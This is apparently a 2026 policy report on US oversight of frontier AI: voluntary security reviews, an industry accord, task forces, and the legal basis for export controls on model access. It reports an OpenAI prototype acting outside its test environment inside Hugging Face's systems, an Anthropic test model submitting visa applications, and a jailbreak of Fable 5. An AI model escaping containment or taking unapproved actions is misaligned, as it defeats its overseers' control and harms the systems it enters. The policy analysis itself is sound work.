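The public knows about the contents only through anonymous sources. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review covers only closed American models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Such a model falls under the review if its benchmark scores show state-of-the-art hacking ability. The sources expected this to include the most powerful models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but possibly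 not those from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also warned that the definition was general enough for a company and the White House to disagree about whether a model met it.

If that account is right, the threshold for review changes over time, because a model that needs a review this year could be unremarkable next year, and an equally capable model released then might not need one. This makes sense if officials mainly worry about what a new model adds to the tools attackers already have, but less sense if some abilities are dangerous however many models have them.

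The reported exemption for open-weight models is the most surprising part. Nvidia, for example, could publish a model for anyone to download without submitting it for review first. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, and two people at the meeting told Gao that administration advisers had ruled out reviewing open-weight models for the time being. A likely motive is competition with China, because American open-weight models are the closest substitutes for the cheap Chinese ones and a review could delay them.

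Exempting open-weight models looks backwards for security, because a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. The exemption may make little difference while the best hacking models are closed, since weaker models would not reach the threshold anyway. It would matter once an American company published an open-weight model that did. Chinese developers would be outside the system with or without the exemption, as they have no reason to hand unreleased models to the NSA.

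Ramkumar wrote that the covered companies "would have to voluntarily submit" their models. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern after release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the system amounts to soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

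### Who decides

By December the public record gave a partial answer to the senators' third question, with power spread over at least six offices.

| Office and head | Role |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Leads the classified hacking tests; its director decides which models are covered frontier models |
| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | Leads work on the voluntary framework and on a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities |
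| Commerce Department (Howard Lutnick) | Advises on the framework, runs export controls and houses the government's AI testing centre |
| National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross) | Advises on the tests and on which models qualify; met with the companies on August 4 |
| White House science office (Michael Kratsios) | Advises on the tests and on which models qualify; joined Cairncross's office in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
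| Director of National Intelligence (Jay Clayton) | Has coordinated AI policy across the government since October |

When the senators wrote, according to Gao, the White House had not given any one department or official full responsibility, and Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. Trump improved on this in October by making Clayton what Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called his "AI czar". Companies now had one person to call, but Clayton's job was to coordinate. The NSA director still decided which models the review covered, and the Commerce Department could still impose export controls.

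The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Lutnick turned it into CAISI, replacing "safety" with "innovation" in its name. On September 29, according to the department's *Super Intelligence* page, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

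In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier. If so, they had already been invited when their offices asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6, which the centre tested.

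Citing unnamed sources, the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

There is a decent argument for the move. The June decisions involved the Commerce Department, several White House offices and outside testers, and the companies got mixed signals about whom they had to satisfy. Having fewer steps between testing and a decision could prevent that. The centre was also never very far from politics, since it already reported to Lutnick, who signed the June directive.

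Still, Anthropic could cite CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards partly because the testers were technical staff, not the officials who had wanted the model gone. The closer those two groups get, the less reason anyone outside the government has to trust such a finding. Informal reporting makes this worse because it may leave no record of who asked for a test or who wanted a conclusion changed. The senators asked about this kind of record-keeping in their seventh question.

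### The SI Force and the outside auditors

After the August framework, the administration's main new idea was to have companies police themselves under White House supervision. On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, part of SpaceX.

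The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give the staff who oversee this work enough power, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave a commercial reason to expect the companies to comply: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

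On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force that took on the job of carrying out the accord. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*); Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

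The force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael's job was to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government early, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That would fill a gap, since in July the public depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face to disclose the break-in themselves.

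On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending about mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves. Executive Order 14409 addresses only part of the first topic. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting.

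At a December 3 meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed that by December 31, 2026 each would set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor. They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce internal controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

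On paper, the accord goes an important step further than the framework, which reviews models that a company plans to release. The accord's controls also apply to what a model does inside the company. Proper controls of this kind might have kept OpenAI's prototype away from Hugging Face's systems. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

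The plan borrows heavily from corporate finance, where internal controls, outside auditors and board audit committees are routine. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, auditors follow detailed standards, and a federal regulator oversees the auditors. The accord has no such law behind it, and there is much less agreement on how to audit an AI model than on how to audit a balance sheet.

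The auditors also do little to answer the senators' fourth question, about a role for independent experts in the government's benchmarking. An auditor works for the company that hired it and checks that company's controls. The December commitments give the auditor no part in the NSA's classified tests, no say in where the threshold lies and no right to publish a disagreement. The science council's report comes a little closer to involving independent experts, because the council includes advisers from outside the government. But the president picks its members, and a general report on risk does not test particular models. University researchers who want to help with the benchmarking still have no identified contact.

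### Gaps in a voluntary review

One gap that the Congressional Research Service saw in a voluntary review, the risk that a major developer declines to join, now looks less worrying. Executives at the big companies think it risky to stay out, which gives the government most of the participation that a licensing law would. But the same pressure weakens the administration's claim that companies are free to choose. The most dangerous model might go unreviewed if its developer can refuse. Companies that can't refuse face something close to a licensing requirement, without the deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

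Based on the reported facts, the narrow criteria are a bigger problem. The test covers only hacking, and American open-weight models are exempt no matter how high they score. Officials may broaden the test after the science council reports on biological risks, but the exemption was deliberate.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether 30 days is long enough, but Fable 5 is a discouraging example. Amazon's researchers had a way around its safeguards within three days of its release, despite the long testing before launch. More time might have helped, but some problems will probably always turn up only after the public gets a model. That favours the administration's case, because the government then needs a way to act quickly after release as well as a review before it. The voluntary framework provides only the review, so in emergencies officials still have to rely on other powers, such as the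 export controls they used in June.

The Congressional Research Service also raised two practical problems. The order relies on agencies' existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget request. If the review works as planned, federal computers will also hold sensitive details of the most capable American models and data on cyber threats, which would make those computers an attractive target for hackers.

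## Positions of developers, advocacy groups and Republican lawmakers

Almost none of the administration's critics wanted the government to ignore dangerous models, but they disagreed about whether officials should be able to stop a company from releasing one. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies the June restrictions affected, disagreed on this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Two days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a law under which the government would block or reverse the release of any frontier model that fails high safety standards. He compared these models to aircraft. He had previously supported only lighter measures, such as transparency laws, because nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. The hacking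 ability of Mythos persuaded him that it was time for binding rules. He wanted the law to protect against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic agrees with the senators that Congress should write the rules, and it is much more specific about what they should contain. On June 12 it objected to the procedure and to how little it took to trigger a recall. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that withdraws a model over one narrow jailbreak would apply to every developer's models. The logic is sound, but officials never announced such a rule. They may have had a narrower one in mind, such as withdrawing a model when the jailbreak is serious and the developer won't fix it.

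A statute alone would not settle when to restrict access to a model, because someone would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to justify it. Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe that severity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it published its own draft method and invited criticism. The senators ask officials for a similar method in their sixth question.

OpenAI published its plan on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. It also wants compulsory testing, but it would leave the decision to release a model with the company. The main differences between Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) are these:

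| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The most capable models, with no figure |
| Main risks | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research | The same, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
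| Who tests | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | CAISI |
| Who decides on release | The government can block or deter it | The company, which must publish the findings and its response |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as this plan | Congress should override those that cover the same risks |

Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release a model even if CAISI had found a serious danger or had not finished testing by a legal deadline. In a critique of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The deadline is a reasonable safeguard against a slow agency, but the plan is weaker when CAISI finishes on time and finds a serious danger. The main pressure on the company would then come from having to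 publish CAISI's findings.

Each plan suits the company behind it to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The exemption for small companies weakens that charge. OpenAI's plan keeps OpenAI in charge of its own launches.

OpenAI's objections in June were consistent with its plan. Altman told employees that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the rollout to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These controls were tighter than OpenAI suggested in its public announcement.

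### Smaller and open-source developers

Smaller companies mostly objected that they could not see the rules. A person familiar with the August briefing said that only a handful of companies attended and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that reportedly determine which models need a review (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that a variety of small firms attended the August 4 meeting. Semafor reported that others in the industry worried that firms that had not attended would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

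The reported exemption spares developers of open-weight models a review, which should help those trying to catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reported that some people argue it could hurt them, because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has approved. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could choose to submit a model for review.

Like the senators, these developers want rules that companies can read in advance. The senators offered them little else. Their letter mentions open-weight models only as Chinese products that might win customers from American companies.

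### The argument that the review is really licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, was one of the first to argue that the voluntary review was not actually voluntary. In *What Should Be Done*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay dated June 26, 2026, he wrote that Executive Order 14409 had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

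The order does not compel anyone, but any company that watched the June shutdown has good reason to wait for officials to approve its next launch.

Federal purchasing could have the same effect without any threat. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, explained that an agency buying AI services can start by giving bidders credit for taking part in the review and later make it a condition of the contract. Contractors then pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it can reach a developer that has never sold anything to the government. FedRAMP, the government's security check for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical necessity for vendors and eventually went into law. Tillipman was making a prediction about AI contracts and did not point to one that already required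 the review. Still, the argument helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which want the government's business, both praised the order.

The evidence about incentives strongly supports the claim of de facto licensing, but there are few cases to support it. The government has forced only one company's models off the market, and it did so after their release, using a power that the order does not mention. A better test would be a case in which a company launches a powerful model over officials' objections and faces no consequences.

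One of Ball's two main reasons for alarm was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials could fix that by setting and publishing the requirements, and the senators asked for much the same.

His other reason is an argument against the power itself. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Companies are also building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, which makes no sense if they may serve only 100 approved customers. Even a clear and fair approval process would take time. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for most of its first three weeks.

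Ball had a personal stake in this, since he was moving to OpenAI at around that time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His stake doesn't determine whether his point about the drawbacks of delay is right, but that point leaves out the benefits. A two-week delay might be worthwhile if it prevented a serious attack.

Critics of regulation have also long argued that officials rarely know enough to weigh such costs against the risks. Amodei conceded that this is often true, though he wants a stronger regulator. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the Trump administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

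In their letter, the senators never describe the system as licensing. They wanted a law that would still let officials act quickly against genuine risks. For someone who thinks delay is the main harm, such a law could make matters worse by making the officials' power permanent.

### Firmer powers with limits

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also called the system de facto licensing in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but he would give the president a clear legal power to restrict models temporarily. He conceded that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". He mainly worried about one president holding the power alone and in secret.

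Conner gave examples of how it could go wrong. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. He offered no evidence that any of this had happened. But the current secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did, which is a good argument for disclosure whoever is president.

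Under his proposal, officials would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whichever legal power officials used, including export controls. The senators also asked about notice and appeals, but they wrote mostly about lost customers and did not mention political favouritism.

Others on this side were open to actual licensing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test frontier models and potentially license them. It also raises doubts about the agencies that now run the tests, because the administration had cut the staff of CISA, one of the three, by a third. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a licensing system may be necessary,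 but that with no formal tests or agreed thresholds this was "the worst version of one". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the August arrangement, writing on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reported.

Tillipman would instead have the Commerce Department's testing centre publish the standards and approve outside testers, while the NSA would supply classified details about threats in a confidential annex. This would keep the test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass, but would let companies and courts see what the label means.

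In *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), a letter to Congress dated July 31, the consumer group Public Citizen and more than 40 other organisations called for an investigation and for binding standards on how companies test and contain their models. They wrote that the OpenAI system had been active outside its test environment for about four days and had taken thousands of actions, and that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion for a week. They argued that because OpenAI had designed the test and set its goals, the public should not have to bear the risk.

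The letter does not mention the Anthropic shutdown. These groups concluded from the summer's events mainly that the government had too little control over AI companies. Their remedy fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the senators' does, because it covers what happens inside a company before release. But it is vague, with no threshold and no agency to enforce it. The groups also wanted states to keep the power to adopt stronger protections, which OpenAI's plan would largely take away in this area.

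### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

The suspicion that the June directive was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has some support. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on federal use of Claude and called it "First Amendment retaliation", according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. However, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the military in April. Lin's finding makes retaliation in June more plausible, but it is not evidence of the Commerce Department's motives.

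Fortune (2026) reported that the contract fight had also deepened hostility towards Anthropic among Trump's technology officials. On the day after the directive, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote on X that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic had recently filed to go public. The post shows that at least one senior official was pleased, but Davies worked for a different department from the one that issued the directive. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic employees and industry experts also thought the action was targeted.

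The best evidence of unequal treatment is that, according to Anthropic, competitors' models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the government left those models on the market.

There is also a good case for the innocent explanation. Security agencies had their own worries about Mythos, which grew as Anthropic gave more companies access, and the White House reportedly opposed an expansion in April. The administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before mid-June, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). That was apparently before Fable 5 came out, so the Amazon jailbreak can't have started the quarrel over access. An official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said openly at launch that a jailbreak was possible, and it maintains that the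 government explicitly approved the release.

OpenAI's experience also counts against the theory, since officials restricted its model two weeks later without any comparable feud. Google also gave the government early access to a model in July. But officials made a request to OpenAI, whereas they gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before the shutdown, which may explain part of the difference.

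The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, which suggests that it did not aim to ruin the company. On June 12, Anthropic described the directive as a probable "misunderstanding", though it had good reason to be polite while trying to get its products back.

On balance, the security concerns were probably real, and the bad relationship made officials quicker to use coercion. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that both sides could use the episode in Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply chain label. The government could cite it as a sign that Anthropic is risky, and Anthropic could cite it as a sign that officials are targeting it. The senators did not allege retaliation in August, but in their seventh question they asked how officials record the changes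 they tell a company to make. Any such records might show whether officials retaliated.

### Republican lawmakers

Members of both parties had asked for clearer rules almost three weeks before the executive order. On May 13, 35 members of the House wrote to Cairncross about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the group, MeriTalk reported. Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed the letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

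They asked for "clear, consistent criteria" for expanding, limiting or delaying access to such models, which is close to what the five senators requested in August. They also wanted a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access, a plan for handling large numbers of newly discovered software flaws, and a way to detect sudden jumps in ability related to hacking, AI research, and biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. The executive order provided much of this, including early access and a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it did not provide public criteria, and its tests cover only hacking.

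The House members left the administration more room to design the system than the senators later did. They asked Cairncross where Congress needed to change the law, while the senators had concluded that a change was necessary. The House members, however, wrote before officials had shut anything down.

Senator Banks sent a separate letter the same day to Bessent, Cairncross, Kratsios, Lutnick and Rubio, who would all receive the five Democrats' letter in August. His tone was much friendlier, and he began by commending them for how they had managed the new threats (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026).

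Senator Banks's August 5 letter to Bessent was still cordial but raised a problem that the voluntary review barely addresses. Only a company's own staff know about its best models at any given moment. Banks called this gap the "undisclosed models loophole", a term from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. In the text his office published, he asked how well companies protect these models from Chinese theft, what would happen if one tried to escape, and when such models might greatly speed up AI research. He also asked how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with them. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, so an AI version would be stronger than a voluntary review but would leave much of the daily work to the industry.

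The senators treated China mainly as a competitor that would gain from American mistakes. Banks worried about theft too, but he suggested that Bessent raise the dangers of unreleased models with Chinese officials. He argued that if a safety measure is worth adopting anyway, the United States loses nothing by asking China to match it, even if China cheats. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

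Another Republican, Ted Budd of North Carolina, raised concerns about secrecy in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (U.S. Senate, 2026), after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside it and publish its research where possible. He noted that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had signed the May letter, went further and told reporters that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency".

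Neither Budd nor Banks mentioned the shutdown of Anthropic's models. Both asked the administration to improve its own system, without asking it to accept new limits on its power to restrict a model.

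## Whether export-control law covers access to an AI model

No court has ruled on the senators' second question, about the government's legal authority to restrict a model, and the answer is unsettled. Lawyers who studied the June 12 directive mostly accept that export law can cover a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough computers run it. Some think it can also cover certain of a model's answers. The lawyers are much more doubtful that it covers every use of a model over the internet, which is what the directive restricted.

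### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule that describes it, so any company can check whether the rule covers its products. An is-informed letter creates a licence requirement only for the company that receives it. Officials identify a risk listed in the regulations and write to the company, which must then get a licence or stop the transactions described in the letter.

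The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. The letters are quick partly because they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler, the head of BIS, explained this difference in the July testimony that S&P Global reported.

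Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named no suspect customer. According to the text News Times (2026) published, it required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any foreign person. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user within a foreign country. The directive was therefore valid for ordinary users only if typing a question into Fable 5 causes an export, re-export or in-country transfer of the model.

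### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a statute about emerging technology and a regulation about foreign military intelligence, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Interim controls suit an emergency, but the department may have skipped the interagency and public-notice process that two Democrats and two Republicans asked about in the House letter of June 18, published by Representative Liccardo's office. In testimony, Kessler explained why other departments didn't have to approve the directive, but not how the models came to count as an emerging technology.

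The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives that concern a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

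The department could reply that a rule covering only Chinese users would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Singapore. This is a fair argument about anonymous accounts, but it is much weaker for foreign employees of a company that Anthropic already knows. The department accepted as much two weeks later, when it exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations.

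Lutnick may have cited both powers because each lacks a limit that the other has. The regulation applies only to a list of target countries, and the statute requires someone to identify an emerging technology. Both powers still require a controlled item and an export.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

Export rules cover physical goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, though the regulations use "required" instead of the statute's "necessary".

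Of the parts of an AI model, the weights best fit what export-control law covers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added some model weights to the control list under entry 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was not enforcing the entry in June 2026, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

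The lack of a working list entry complicates the department's position but probably doesn't defeat it. The military-intelligence rule applies to any item subject to the export regulations, which cover most American software and technology whether or not a list entry names it.

Lutnick's wording is a bigger difficulty because he put the licence requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not on their weights. Mayer Brown considers this the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology, and notes that he didn't specify which other items the models are necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996, long before AI models like Fable existed.

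Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for widely distributed software, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a "plausible out". But the exception seems a poor fit, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 widely without ever distributing the model. The department would probably win on this point regarding the weights, and perhaps regarding the models too.

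### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

The department has a harder time showing that any of the model's technology left Anthropic. A customer sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. To treat this as an export of the model, the department would have to show that the exchange "releases" the model's technology to the customer.

BIS's own past positions suggest the opposite. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use remotely. Under these opinions, as Mayer Brown summarises them, remote access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and they were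 still on the BIS website when the department wrote to Anthropic.

Commerce's best reply is that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would have trouble dismissing the risk in court.

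The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release, because slow reverse engineering does not make object code one. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is very hard to read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations still don't count giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

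That comparison is persuasive, but it is imperfect because the exclusion covers only people inside the United States. Distillation is also a better reason to restrict customers who send millions of queries than those who send one.

### Whether a model's answers are technology

The department could instead argue that a model's answers are controlled technology. Customers receive the answers, so the department would not have to prove that the model's weights were released. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible for answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack.

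Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published before the June dispute, goes further and argues that existing law clearly covers some outputs. A schematic for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model produced it. The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers for information about weapons. Every model answered straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, with information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. The tests concerned the State Department's weapons rules, which are separate from the Commerce Department's, although both define controlled information by its content.

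This is probably the government's strongest legal argument, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Lutnick did not mention individual answers in his letter or specify which kinds were dangerous, and an answer the model has not yet written is only potentially accessible.

Rozenshtein writes that to justify a complete ban on foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so that blocking everything was the only safe precaution. That is a question of fact, and the evidence since June has mostly favoured Anthropic. Anthropic says government testers judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the Amazon researchers did get past them, and officials may not have had the testers' results on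 June 12.

An urgent threat is a good reason to let the department use its powers quickly, before officials have all the facts, and judges often defer to officials on national security. But urgency doesn't make an ordinary conversation with a model an export if it isn't one under the law.

### A Canadian employee in New York

Suppose a Canadian citizen working for a bank in New York on a temporary visa types a prompt into Fable 5 and receives some code.

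The employee is a foreign person under the regulations. If she had a green card, the export rules would treat her like an American. Under the deemed-export rule, "any release in the United States" of technology or source code to her counts as an export to Canada.

She never sees the model's weights or source code, so on the usual reading Anthropic has not released Fable 5 to her. She does receive the code in the model's answer, though, and that may count as source code. If she asked for a script to sort payroll records, there is no obvious reason anyone would need a licence to send it to Canada. If the model wrote a working attack on another bank's computers, the department could argue that this code is controlled. Even then, the usual rules depend on the country. According to Just Security's article on outputs, giving information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the law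 may forbid giving the same information to a Russian in Russia.

Anthropic would probably be legally responsible for any violation. The article argues that the company counts as the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so Anthropic could be liable even if the employee used a jailbreak.

The table compares her position with some similar cases, under the usual rules and before any special letter.

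| Case | Probable result under the usual rules |
|---|---|
| She receives ordinary code in New York | No release of the model, and no licence for the code |
| She receives controlled attack code in New York | Arguably a deemed export of the code to Canada; a licence may or may not be necessary |
| She receives controlled attack code in Toronto | Arguably an ordinary export of the code to Canada, with the same question about a licence |
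| She works for Anthropic and can open the model's weights | Probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export to Canada if the weights are controlled |

Lutnick's letter required a licence in all these cases, whatever she asked for. This also departed from recent practice. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in an interview for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials then generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business. He thought there were probably ways to regulate remote access to a model but found it unclear how the existing rules would do so.

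The department had its clearest authority over Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those with access to the model weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that they were also among the people the company needed to repair the safeguards. In the June 26 letter quoted by Axios, Lutnick exempted them from the restrictions on Mythos 5. So the department first lifted some of the restrictions that were easiest to defend legally, while still barring ordinary foreign customers from Fable 5, where its legal case was weaker.

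### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to export rules. It was still pending in Congress at the end of June. The bill responded to concern that Chinese companies were renting restricted American chips through cloud services, which gave them the computing power without a shipment that BIS could stop.

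Mayer Brown argues that the House would not have needed the bill if BIS already had this power. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is a weak guide to what the whole Congress meant in 2018. The three BIS opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency understood its power, although an agency can change its position if it explains why.

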